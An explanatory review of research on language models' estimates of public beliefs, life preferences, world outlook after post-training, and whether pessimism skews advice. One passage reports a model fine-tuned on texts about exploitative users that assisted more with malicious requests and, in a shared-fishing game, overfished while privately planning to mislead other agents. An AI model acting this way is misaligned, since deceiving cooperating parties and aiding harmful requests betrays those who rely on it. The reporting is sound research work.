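Perception gaps could mislead a model trained on human writing. If many writers assume that their neighbours are selfish, the model could learn either that people are selfish or that people wrongly believe others are selfish.

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) tested whether models can represent a mistaken belief of this kind. They used a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, part of the 2021–2022 Gallup World Poll. Respondents said whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and estimated what share of their compatriots would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people guessed 43%. Across the 125 countries, the average gap was 28.7 percentage points.

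In the most detailed version of the test, the prompt gave a model a country's name, its average age, schooling and religiosity, some economic figures, its average temperature and the true share of people willing to pay. The model had to estimate what share people in that country believed were willing. For Argentina, the prompt stated that 62.2% were willing. In the survey, people there underestimated this share by 24.1 points, so the correct answer was about 38%.

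| | Average gap, in points | Error with full information | Error with only the country's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 28.7 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.0 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4 | 13.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2 | 14.8 | 13.0 |

Claude did about as well as regressions fitted to most of the countries and tested on the rest; the regressions had errors of 4.7 to 4.8 points. GPT and Gemini did worse when given more information. Powdthavee and Geiger found that both models relied too heavily on the true share of willing people, so their estimates of what the public believed that share to be were too close to the true figure. The models either had too little information about how badly people misjudge one another or didn't use what they had.

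Claude's estimated gaps also had a correlation of 0.77 with the real ones, but this overstates the model's accuracy. Each gap is the true share of willing people minus a belief about that share, and the real and estimated gaps use the same true share. A model that answered 43% for every country would still produce large gaps where many people are willing to pay and small gaps where few are, much like the real gaps. The error in percentage points is a better measure of the model's accuracy.

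To check whether the models had memorised the survey, Powdthavee and Geiger changed parts of the prompt. They gave low willingness figures to countries with high willingness and high figures to those with low willingness, and they attached the data of rich countries to the names of poor ones. False willingness figures raised the errors of GPT, Gemini and Llama by 1.6 to 5.3 points, while false names made almost no difference. They take this as a sign that the models were reasoning from the data. Claude, the most accurate model, barely got worse under either change, which could also happen if it gave most countries similar figures.

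Memorisation could still have helped the models. The survey results came out in early 2024, after GPT-4o mini's training data ended but before Claude's and Llama's did. Gemini had the most recent training data and did worst, which counts against memorisation as the main explanation. But a model could have learned the main finding, that people guess 43% when the truth is 69%, without memorising figures for 125 countries. Some models also did well on less famous gaps. On 24 questions about American support for particular climate policies, Llama's average error was 3.7 points and Claude's was 8.3, though GPT's was 17.0 and Gemini gave no estimates.

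At least two models, then, could distinguish a gloomy public belief from the truth. The full prompt made this much easier by stating the truth and asking explicitly what people thought. The test doesn't show what the same models would have estimated if asked how many people are willing to pay.

A similar test for happiness would be to ask a model, for each country in the Ipsos survey, what share of people call themselves happy and what share their compatriots think would say so. For South Korea, the first answer should be far higher than the second. Low figures for both would mean the model had reproduced the public's mistake, while high figures for both would mean it had failed to account for that mistake in the second answer.

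### Choosing between two lives

Satisfaction scores are only indirect evidence of what makes a life go well. A more direct method is to describe two whole lives and ask which is better. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far more capable model than those in the satisfaction study, and about 2,900 Americans, whose answers they weighted to match the adult population.

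The researchers started from 28 invented life stories, each a few paragraphs long. They also wrote a sample story, not used in the test, about Mia, who grows up poor in Tennessee, tours with her brothers in a folk band, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. They randomly varied details of the stories, including the person's income, their age at death (between 60 and 90) and whether the story mentioned hardship at work. People read two stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same task and told it to answer as an adult American. In one version it had to choose immediately, and in the other it could reason first.

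Two American participants who read the same pair of lives chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a random participant more often, about 66% of the time when it chose immediately and 68% when it reasoned first.

This is less remarkable than it sounds, because people's choices are noisy. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later chose the same life only about 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 was much more consistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the noise and estimated that GPT-5.4 matched the true majority on 86% of pairs without reasoning and 92% with it. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

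The team also calculated how much income each feature of a life was worth by comparing its effect on choices with the effect of income. When GPT-5.4 chose immediately, its choices put about 45% more value on a long life than people's did and about 30% less on avoiding hardship at work, but neither difference was statistically significant. When it reasoned first, its choices put about 130% more value on a long life and about 75% more on avoiding hardship, though only the first difference was clearly more than chance. The model therefore gave hardship too little weight without reasoning and perhaps too much with it, whereas a general tendency to exaggerate what goes wrong would be expected to give it too much weight in both cases.

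Unlike the World Values Survey, the stories and the human choices were not public when the team tested the model, so it could not have learned the answers in training. The model did worse on some related tasks. Giving it a respondent's age, sex, family situation and attitudes barely improved its predictions, so it seems to have learned what Americans typically want but not how they differ.

GPT-4o mini, which was also used in the satisfaction and climate studies, matched people's choices less well than the larger models did. Some of the errors in those studies may therefore come from using small models, and repeating the satisfaction study with current models could produce smaller errors.

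A model that matches people's choices between lives may still misjudge how satisfied people are, because choosing between Mia and a married pastor requires only a ranking. The model could rank every pair of lives as most Americans do but guess a satisfaction score of 4 for people who would give themselves an 8.

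## Whether language models describe the world as good or bad

A model's general description of the world can differ from what it has learned about particular facts. For example, a model may correctly answer that the death rate of young children has more than halved since 1990 and still answer "no" when asked whether the world is safe. The two answers are compatible, since people who know how many children still die may find the figure encouraging or appalling.

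In a study of eight models from six companies, the models described the world as worse than people do. The researchers suspect that post-training is the main reason, but they compared only one base model with the assistant built from it.

### Eighteen statements about the world

The questionnaire they used comes from research on primal world beliefs. *Primal World Beliefs* (Clifton, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced a 99-statement version. Its raw material included more than 80,000 tweets that began with "The world is…", according to *Predictors of young adults primal world beliefs in eight countries* (2025). *Brief Measures of the Four Highest-Order Primal World Beliefs*, by Clifton and Yaden, later shortened it to 18 statements that measure four beliefs.

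| Scale | Statements | Agreeing raises the score | Agreeing lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | "I tend to see the world as pretty safe" | "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place" |
| Enticing | 7 | "The world is an abundant place with tons and tons to offer" | "Most things in life are kind of boring" |
| Alive | 5 | "What happens in the world is meant to happen" | "Events seem to lack any cosmic or bigger purpose" |
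| Good | 15 of the same 18 | "Most things in the world are good" | "Most things have a habit of getting worse" |

Respondents choose one of six answers, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (5). Seven statements describe the world unfavourably or as lacking purpose, and *Primals Inventories Administration Instructions* (Clifton, 2021) gives the rule for reversing their scores, which is to subtract them from 5. Each scale's score is the average of its statements' scores. The Good scale includes all the Safe and Enticing statements and two from Alive, so a lower score on any of those three scales usually lowers the Good score too.

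According to the instructions, the statements are about "the actual world as it is now" and there are no wrong answers. Few of the statements have much to do with how well people's lives are going. Safe is the most relevant scale, and the statement that most things tend to get worse is the closest to a factual belief about a trend. Alive is the least relevant, since a physicist who thinks that events have no purpose would score low on it but might still believe that most people live well.

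### Eight models and 5,171 people

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave the 18 statements to two models each from Anthropic and OpenAI and one each from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models ranged from the small GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered the questionnaire ten times and had to reply to every statement with one of the six phrases. The team sent each statement separately, so a model could not see its earlier answers.

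As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four scales, although Claude Opus 5 came close. The human averages come from the 5,171 adults in Clifton and Yaden's sample. The team points out that the eight models are not independent evidence, because they learned from overlapping text and their makers use broadly similar post-training methods. Some models may also have learned from the output of others.

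Part of the gap could come from models choosing cautious answers. A model that took the favourable side of every statement but only ever answered "slightly agree" or "slightly disagree" would score 3 on every scale. That is below the human averages for Good (3.35) and Enticing (3.83) but above the human average for Safe (2.88). The models' low Safe scores are therefore better evidence of a negative outlook than their low Enticing scores.

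The same eight models also answered a longer survey of 42 philosophical questions. One asked whether human life is, on balance, something to affirm and celebrate or something to endure and accept, and the models chose the first. This suggests that they are not thoroughly bleak, though the question had only two options and most people would probably choose the same one. Someone can think the world is dangerous and unfair and still think life is worth living. Together, the two results suggest that the models' darker answers are more about the state of the world than the value of being alive.

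### How steady the answers are

A questionnaire score is only useful if it stays roughly the same when nothing important has changed. People's scores are fairly stable. Clifton, Baker and colleagues retested respondents on the 99-statement version and found average correlations of 0.88 after two weeks and 0.77 after 19 months. As one would expect, people who scored high on Safe also tended to be optimistic (a correlation of 0.61), and those who scored high on Enticing tended to be less depressed (−0.52).

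Each model's scores also varied less across its ten rounds than average scores differed between models. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded all 18 statements, the scale averages changed by only 0.15 points on average, and the correlation between the two versions was 0.99. The results therefore don't depend on the exact published wording, which the models may have seen in training.

But a program that answered "disagree" to everything would also be perfectly consistent. In people, the scores correlate with optimism and depression, which suggests that they measure more than a habit of answering in a certain way. The models would need a similar check, such as whether a model with a low Safe score also gives higher estimates of danger when asked about a particular journey or neighbourhood. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say researchers should also look inside the models for representations that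 correspond to the answers.

Telling the model in one sentence that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or an accountant who helps clients evade taxes had little effect on the four scores, although it changed many answers on the philosophical survey. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to play the last role.) A prompt setting out four principles from contemplative traditions made the models' outlook more positive. Long conversations between two copies of a model raised all four scores.

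The small effect of the roles suggests that the scores reflect something about the model that persists across roles. The effect of the contemplative prompt is harder to interpret because the prompt tells the model how to regard the world, which is also what the questionnaire measures. A higher score may only mean that the model followed the prompt. A score obtained without a prompt describes a model's default answers, and a company that adds its own instructions to a product may get different answers.

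### One base model and its assistant

The study's most important comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The base version scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive and just below it on Enticing. The post-trained version scored below the human range on Good, Safe and Alive.

If negative web text were the main cause of the dark outlook, the base model should already have had it, so this result counts against that theory. It also casts doubt on the idea that post-training corrects a gloomy outlook learned from text, because here post-training seems to have made the outlook darker.

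Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest this may be because a model that has learned to look for possible harm in all kinds of requests comes to represent the world as less safe and less good. Llama's post-training included much besides safety training, and they compared only two versions, so they can't identify which part was responsible. The study's abstract refers to "base models", but the team tested only one.

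### What the base model's scores could mean

There are reasons to doubt the base model's scores, which makes the drop from base model to assistant less informative. The base model received each statement as part of a plain transcript with a user and an assistant. Its answers varied more than the assistant's, so the team gave it the questionnaire twenty times instead of ten.

A model might score in the human range even if its answers depend little on the content of the statements. The study's graphs mark the human range as one standard deviation either side of the mean. The table compares that range with the scores that three careless ways of answering would produce under Clifton's scoring rules.

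| Scale | Human mean | Human range | "Agree" every time | "Strongly agree" every time | Random answers, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 2.62 to 4.08 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 1.97 to 3.79 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 3.06 to 4.60 | 2.71 | 2.86 | 2.50 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.86 to 4.16 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 2.50 |

The base model scored within the human range on Good, Safe and Alive and below it on Enticing. A respondent who agreed with everything, including both that the world is safe and that it is dangerous, would show the same pattern. The options also came in a fixed order with "strongly agree" first, so a model that favoured the first option would show it too.

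This does not prove that the base model answered without regard to what the statements said, but earlier research gives some reason to suspect it. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that all the models it tested favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and that base models' answers were close to uniform after adjusting for the order of the options. Evidence of a tendency to agree is weaker. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) measured a slight tendency to agree in one Llama 2 model and the opposite in a larger one. All of these models are older than Llama 3.1. The base model's answers to individual statements would settle the matter, because a model whose answers depend on what the statements say should rarely agree with two opposite statements.

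The assistant's low score on Safe is more trustworthy. Three of the six Safe statements are favourable and three unfavourable, so any respondent who always gives the same answer *a* scores

(3*a* + 3(5 − *a*)) / 6 = 2.5

The post-trained Llama scored below 1.97, the bottom of the human range. Giving the same answer to every statement can't produce a score that low, so the model must have disagreed with statements that the world is safe, agreed with statements that it is dangerous, or both. Its low score therefore reflects negative answers about the world. It is less certain that the base model answered as humans do.

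If the base model was hardly responding to the statements, its scores are weak evidence of what it had learned from web text. It could have learned a gloomy view of the world that showed in its answers only after post-training taught it to answer questions. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a comparable pattern with factual statements. It compared models' answers with their internal representations and found that some base models judged negated statements poorly even though they represented them better than their answers suggested. Post-training corrected these answers, while answers on a range of other facts changed only slightly in most of the model families. The study did not test outlook, but it shows that a change in answers after post-training need not mean a change in what the model represents.

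A base model whose answers do depend on the questions may be predicting what a typical person would say in a questionnaire, and people who describe the world as fairly good are common in its training text. It could make that prediction accurately and still underestimate how many Tajiks are satisfied with their lives.

### People as the yardstick

The comparison is also with people, who are often too pessimistic about how others live. If writers pass on all of their pessimism, a model that learns from them should score within the human range. Taken at face value, the Llama result is evidence that web text did not make the base model gloomier than people are, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the same mistaken pessimism from that text.

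The human range is also wide. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within the range and a sixth fall below it. A model that scored 2.0 on Safe would count as within the range even though most people see the world as much safer.

The people in the sample had chosen to take part, and most were English speakers in the United States. People who choose to answer a questionnaire about the world may find the world more interesting than others do, which would raise the human average on Enticing in particular. A sample from Lebanon or Malawi might well give lower averages on Safe. Compared with such a sample, the eight models could look less gloomy, or not gloomy at all. The choice of sample matters less when comparing the two versions of Llama with each other, because the gap between them does not depend on it.

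### Harm, purpose and denial

Training a model to anticipate harm could plausibly explain a low score on Safe. It is a poor explanation for a low score on Alive, because a dangerous request is not evidence that events lack a cosmic purpose.

The Alive score may have fallen because assistants learn to deny having feelings or a special place in the universe. Two of the five Alive statements are that events often seem to happen to help the respondent, and that "The universe needs me for something important". Suppose people average 3 on each Alive statement, and a model gives the same answers as people except that it strongly disagrees with these two, scoring 0 on each. Its Alive score drops from 3.0 to 1.8, just below the human range. Both statements also count towards Good, which falls by 0.4 to about 2.95. The model would seem to have a more negative view of the world, although it had only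 denied some claims about itself.

This can't fully explain Llama's lower scores, because its Good score fell below 2.62 and neither statement counts towards Safe. But it could account for much of the drop in two of the three scales, which leaves the Safe score as the main evidence that post-training made the model's descriptions of the world more negative.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for both explanations in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. They partly reversed the effect of safety training in three small open models from the Llama and Gemma families. The models' answers to 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, then moved closer to people's answers, including on hope and well-being. Lopez-Sola and colleagues cite this result to support their view.

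A second intervention, which made the same models more inclined to claim consciousness, moved their answers about 2.6 times as far towards people's answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that training models not to attribute consciousness to themselves may be part of why the models' other answers change.

The changes were also modest on at least one question close to well-being, which asked how much control respondents have over their lives. On a scale from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.54. The ordinary assistants averaged 0.10, and 0.18 after their safety training was partly reversed. A language model has no life to control in the usual sense, so a low answer isn't obviously pessimistic. The overall measure records how close the answers are to people's, not how cheerful they are.

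### Other assistants and other text

Post-training affects tone differently in different models. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) compared base and post-trained models from three families in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave each model the opening of a reply to a puzzle or question, let it continue, and had another model rate how much frustration or despair the continuation expressed. The three base models expressed broadly similar levels of distress. Post-training increased expressed distress in Google's Gemma but reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. From a neutral opening, the post-trained Gemma produced strongly distressed text 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

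A model could easily be distressed by a puzzle without believing that the world is dangerous, or the reverse. Still, Soligo and colleagues might have concluded that post-training makes models more distressed if they had tested only Gemma, or less distressed if they had tested only Qwen. Results from one Llama model are similarly weak evidence about the outlook of language models in general.

*Social Priors*, by a team at the University of Toronto, provides direct evidence that text can change these scores. The team trained copies of one model on four sets of about 12,000 invented documents, such as news articles and policy briefs. The sets described people using AI systems for the same tasks but with different motives. Documents about users who exploit others lowered the model's scores on Good and Safe in the 99-statement questionnaire, and documents about users who help others raised them.

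The team repeated the test with OLMo, an open model:

| Scale | Documents about helpful users | Documents about exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Safe | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The difference on Safe is larger than the standard deviation among people on the short questionnaire. None of the documents was about how safe the world is in general, so the models generalized from text about one group of people to the world as a whole. This gives some support to web text as a possible cause, but, as with other fine-tuning experiments, the size of the effect is weak evidence about pretraining.

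The result also makes the suggestion about safety training more plausible. A model that learned to expect bad motives from its users came to rate the world as less safe, and safety training also gives a model many examples of users with bad motives. Text and post-training could therefore make a model's view of the world more negative in much the same way, and both may have done so in the eight models.

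Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose a better test, in which one open model answers the questionnaire after every stage of its training. If the Safe score falls when developers add examples of harmful requests, but not when they add examples of helpful answers, safety training would be the likely cause. Developers have already released versions from intermediate stages for several model families, including some that *Represented but misread* examined. The test should shuffle the answer options and report the answers to opposite statements, so that a base model that agrees with everything isn't mistaken for one with a human outlook.

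## Whether a pessimistic model gives crisis-driven advice

A model's estimates and outlook matter to most users only if they affect its advice. Crisis-driven advice means recommending urgent, expensive or protective action because the model overestimates how likely or how large a problem is. For example, a couple in Tajikistan might ask whether their daughter can safely take the bus to school, and a model that overestimates the risk of bus crashes might recommend a private driver they can barely afford.

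Advice can sound gloomy without being crisis-driven. Very few homes burn in any year, but telling someone to fit a smoke alarm is justified caution because an alarm costs little and a fire can kill. A charity may also know that about 88% of survey respondents in Tajikistan put themselves on the satisfied side of the scale and still spend its whole budget on the other 12%, because it gives priority to the worst off. Its plan would be crisis-driven if it sent food to every household because it wrongly believed that most were hungry.

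People who ask for advice also differ from the average person. Few homes have a gas leak, but someone who asks a chatbot about a smell of gas is much more likely than average to have one. A model that relied only on national figures would be too reassuring, and posts by people who have had leaks might be a better guide.

### When an overestimate changes the advice

Suppose a measure costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100. Without the measure, the average loss is the risk multiplied by 100, so it is worth buying when the risk is above 10%. If the true risk is 5%, the average loss is 5, and paying 10 to prevent it is a waste.

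Now suppose writers describe each case of trouble three times as often as each case without it. By the earlier formula for reporting bias, trouble makes up this share of the accounts:

3 × 0.05 / (3 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 13.6%

A model that took this share as the risk would expect an average loss of 13.6 and recommend the measure. The same exaggeration makes no difference to some other decisions:

| True risk | Share in text | Best choice | Advice based on the text |
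|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 5% | 13.6% | Don't buy | Buy |
| 8% | 20.7% | Don't buy | Buy |
| 40% | 66.7% | Buy | Buy |

With these numbers, the advice is wrong only when the true risk is between about 3.6% and 10%. Testing a model only on clearly serious or clearly trivial risks would therefore reveal no harm from pessimism, even if the model's estimates were badly inflated.

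Errors in the other direction can cost more. If writers described trouble a third as often as its absence, a true risk of 20% would look like 7.7% to a model. The model would advise against the measure, and the user would face an average loss of 20 to save 10. The threefold exaggeration wastes at most about 6.4 on average. Leaning towards caution makes sense when nobody knows the risk well and protection is cheap. Paying 10 at a true risk of 5% can also make sense if losing 100 would ruin the buyer, which is why people buy insurance.

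### Training a model on darker text about people

*Social Priors* comes closest to a causal test of whether negative text changes what a model does. The experiment trained models on documents about AI users with different motives, covering 1,625 realistic uses of AI assistants, such as a researcher surveying a field. In one set of documents, the researcher wants to make findings accessible to the public, and in another, the researcher leaves out contrary evidence to mislead funders. The other two sets describe people who pursue their own goals fairly or who just want to finish the task.

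The team trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on each set. The copies differed in their behavior as well as in how they rated the world. Below, the dark-text model is the copy trained on documents about exploitative users, and the bright-text model is the one trained on documents about helpful users.

The team then had the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may send some of it back. In these versions the model first saw a record of ten past exchanges:

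| Other player | Bright-text model sent | Dark-text model sent |
|---|---|---|
| A person who had returned plenty | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| An AI user who had returned plenty | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A person who had returned little | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device that had returned little | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The second row looks most like crisis-driven behaviour, because the dark-text model held back money despite a good record. But when asked how much an AI user with that record would return, both models predicted about $15. The dark text changed the model's choice without making its forecast more pessimistic, so the threshold example does not describe what happened. In the third row, the dark-text model made the better decision, since sending money to someone who keeps it is a poor investment.

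The dark-text model was more trusting than the original model on one measure and less trusting on others. It sent a stranger with no record about $3.50, while the original sent $1.50. But its questionnaire score for trust in people fell from 4.0 to 1.7 out of 5, and it sent $3.70 to the AI user who had returned plenty, compared with the original's $6.00. When the team repeated the experiment with OLMo, the dark-text version sent a stranger $1.10, the original $2.30 and the bright-text version $3.40.

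The dark-text model also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other version of Qwen did so for more than 2%. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described her as unappreciated and looking for emotional balance, while the dark-text model described her as using the task "as a tool for emotional leverage". An assistant working from the second description would probably give her different advice about her marriage.

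The dark-text model was suspicious, but it helped more with malicious requests than the original did, scoring 0.27 compared with 0.03 on the team's scale of how fully a model assists. On a personality test, the share of its answers that indicated psychopathy rose from 2% to 96%. The training may therefore have taught the model to act like the people in the documents as well as to expect the worst of them, and only that expectation would lead to crisis-driven advice.

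The results on cooperation have the same ambiguity. Five simulated fishers share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100 tons. If each catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills completely. Groups of five original models kept the fish from running out for the full 12 months in all five runs. With one dark-text model in the group, none of 15 runs lasted that long, and they averaged 3.7 months. That model caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and its private notes included plans to mislead the others. With one bright-text model instead, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year. The dark-text model caused the crisis here, which is different from overreacting to one.

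A smaller experiment used text closer to news about disasters, which often blames nobody. The team trained another copy of Qwen on sad accounts of bad luck, such as a late frost that kills a family's fruit blossom. This model did not come to expect bad motives from users, and its replies to people seeking advice were about as validating as the original's. But it sent only $2.50 in a trust game where the original sent $3.50, even though it expected about the same return. It also gave less in a game where it could get nothing back, which suggests a general reluctance to give money away more than a fear of losing it. The team trained only one such copy, so the difference could partly be chance.

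A small share of dark text can change the model's beliefs. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training material, the model endorsed the dark description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. However, this was extra training at the end, and the documents all had the same message. The decisions were also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how real users would fare.

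### A neighbourhood's reputation

A place's reputation can affect a model's answers even without special training. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They gave the models the neighbourhood's name, its latitude and longitude, or both.

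When most models were given only coordinates, they rated every neighbourhood in Chicago almost the same. When they were given the neighbourhood's name, their ratings varied much more, and in both Chicago and Los Angeles the ratings tended to be lower where police had recorded more violent crime. The name therefore gave the models some accurate information about risk. But it also lowered ratings more in neighbourhoods with a larger share of Black residents in Chicago and of Hispanic residents in Los Angeles.

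The Chicago data can't be used to test whether this penalty goes beyond the real difference in crime, because recorded crime is largely higher in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (a correlation of 0.75). The overlap is smaller in Los Angeles, where Nguyen and Lin matched 28 pairs of neighbourhoods with similar rates of violent crime. In each pair, one neighbourhood was at least half Hispanic and the other at most a quarter. All seven models rated the more Hispanic neighbourhoods lower, by an average of 0.18 to 2.30 points depending on the model. For six of the models, the gap nearly disappeared when they were given only the coordinates.

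In a separate analysis that also controlled for income, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed by an estimated 1.14 points between a neighbourhood that is 11% Hispanic and one that is 78% Hispanic. If a visitor takes a taxi whenever the rating is below 5, a drop from 5.5 to about 4.4 would make her pay for a ride that she would not have taken in an equally safe area with a different name. A drop from 9 to 7.9 would not change her decision.

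The study does not establish that models exaggerate danger in general. A safety rating has no correct value, so the gap could mean that models rate Hispanic neighbourhoods too low, others too high, or both. The matched neighbourhoods may also differ in ways that matter to pedestrians, such as street lighting, and recorded crime depends partly on where police patrol. Nguyen and Lin checked for the effect of patrols by using homicides, which police record almost everywhere. They found that the caution in the models' answers followed homicides more closely than offences that officers mostly find on patrol.

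Nguyen and Lin also do not trace the reputation to a source. It could have come from crime reports, housing advertisements, casual prejudice in forums, or accurate accounts of poverty. When they swapped neighbourhood names between Chicago and Los Angeles, as in "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. The model may have responded to the name alone, or it may have identified the real neighbourhood despite the wrong city.

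Nguyen and Lin told GPT-4o-mini how each neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within its city, but in Los Angeles the neighbourhood's name still lowered the rating more where more Hispanic people live. In Chicago the corresponding effect weakened but did not disappear. Leaving out the name would remove the penalty, but also most of the model's useful information about risk.

### Preferences for inaction and agreement

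Some biases in language models should make crisis-driven advice less likely. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models had a stronger omission bias than people, more often favouring doing nothing in moral dilemmas. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reworded from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas, where people did not show them.

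*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a friend who could put down a badly injured deer. In one version he waits for instructions, and in the other he will go ahead unless someone stops him. A model that answers "no" both to asking him to do it and to stopping him recommends doing nothing each time, but the deer lives on in pain in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

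Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 such pairs. The share of pairs in which a model chose inaction both times ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. The bias towards inaction is common but not universal, since Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias and chose action in both versions of 23% of the pairs.

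These rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. The average rate of double inaction was about 30% on these and about 12% on a sample of those they left out. Also, "no" always meant inaction, so the test can't distinguish a preference for doing nothing from a preference for the word "no". Small changes in layout can also affect a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

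Inaction can also be the protective choice. A model that leans towards "no" would advise against buying an unnecessary alarm, but also against letting a ten-year-old walk home alone. A bias towards inaction therefore discourages costly interventions more than it discourages worry.

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* compares models with and without fine-tuning and concludes that both biases probably come from fine-tuning, a finding relevant to the theory about web text. Post-training may also have made one Llama model describe the world as less safe. A developer's training could make a model describe more danger while recommending less action, and a questionnaire about the world would reveal only the change in how it describes the world.

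Agreeableness has a less predictable effect. *Social Priors* includes 300 requests for personal advice, with replies scored from 1 to 5 on traits such as how much they validate the user. The original OLMo model and the versions trained on anything other than exploitative users scored 4.2 to 4.5 on validation and on acceptance of the user's framing. The dark-text version scored 3.7 on validation and 3.9 on acceptance. A very agreeable assistant could tell an optimist that a risky loan is a good idea and agree with an anxious user that the same loan would be a disaster. Its errors would depend on the user's mood, so they would not be consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic.

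### How models weigh gains and losses

A model could also give overly protective advice because it puts too much weight on losses, even if it estimates the risks accurately. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found little sign of this. They asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. When models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine post-trained models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. The one base model they tested also rated gains as more intense, which is preliminary evidence that training on text alone doesn't make models rate losses as more intense than gains.

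The stronger reaction to gains depended on the rating format. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, it disappeared in one and reversed in the other. The ratings are models' answers to a question about feelings and are not evidence that models feel anything.

Choices between a gamble and a sure amount are more relevant to advice. Researchers describe how much more a loss weighs than a gain with a number, λ. For an even chance of winning £10 or losing £6, a simple version of the calculation is

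value = ½ × 10 − ½ × λ × 6

In classic research on people, λ is about 2.25. The gamble then has a value of −1.75, so a typical person would refuse it. In the models, λ ranged from about 0.9 to 1.6. A model with a λ of 1.2 would accept the gamble, because its value is then +1.4. If models give advice the same way they make their own choices, their advice may lead people to take more risk than they are comfortable with.

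These prompts stated the odds, so the study did not test whether models overestimate risks. Five of the nine post-trained models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. This suggests that some models would handle the threshold decision well if given the true risk of 5%. If so, a wrong recommendation from them would be more likely to come from a bad risk estimate than from loss aversion. But the stakes were tiny, and a model might weigh the loss of a home or a child's health differently.

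### Advice to charities and governments

None of these experiments compared a model's advice on a charity's question when it was given accurate figures with its advice when it was not. The effect of pessimism on such advice therefore has to be inferred from what each decision depends on.

| What the advice depends on | Example question | Possible effect of a gloomy error | Possible effect of a rosy error |
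|---|---|---|---|
| A level | Should we help every household or look for those in need? | Money goes to households that are fine | Some households in need get nothing |
| A trend | Should we continue a long-running programme? | A successful programme ends because nothing seems to have improved | Support ends before the problem is solved |
| What works | Which of two programmes helps more per dollar? | Often none, if the error is the same for both | Often none, if the error is the same for both |

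An overestimate of need can make a model's advice more expensive. Suppose an aid kit costs 10 per household, and a visit to check whether a household needs one costs 3. If *s* is the share of households in need, giving kits to everyone costs 10 per household, and visiting first costs 3 + 10*s*. Giving kits to everyone is cheaper when *s* is above 70%. If half the households need a kit but a model estimates 75%, it will recommend kits for all, and the charity will spend 10 per household instead of 8. If 30% need one and the model estimates 56%, it will still recommend visits, so the error won't change what the charity spends.

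Errors about trends could do more damage because they affect whether people believe efforts to improve things work. Someone who thinks extreme poverty has almost doubled in recent decades could reasonably want to abandon the policies behind growth in Asia. But a model that learned only the good news could be equally misleading about Sub-Saharan Africa, where the number of people in extreme poverty is still growing. A government that assumed the earlier decline in poverty would continue by itself might cut support too soon.

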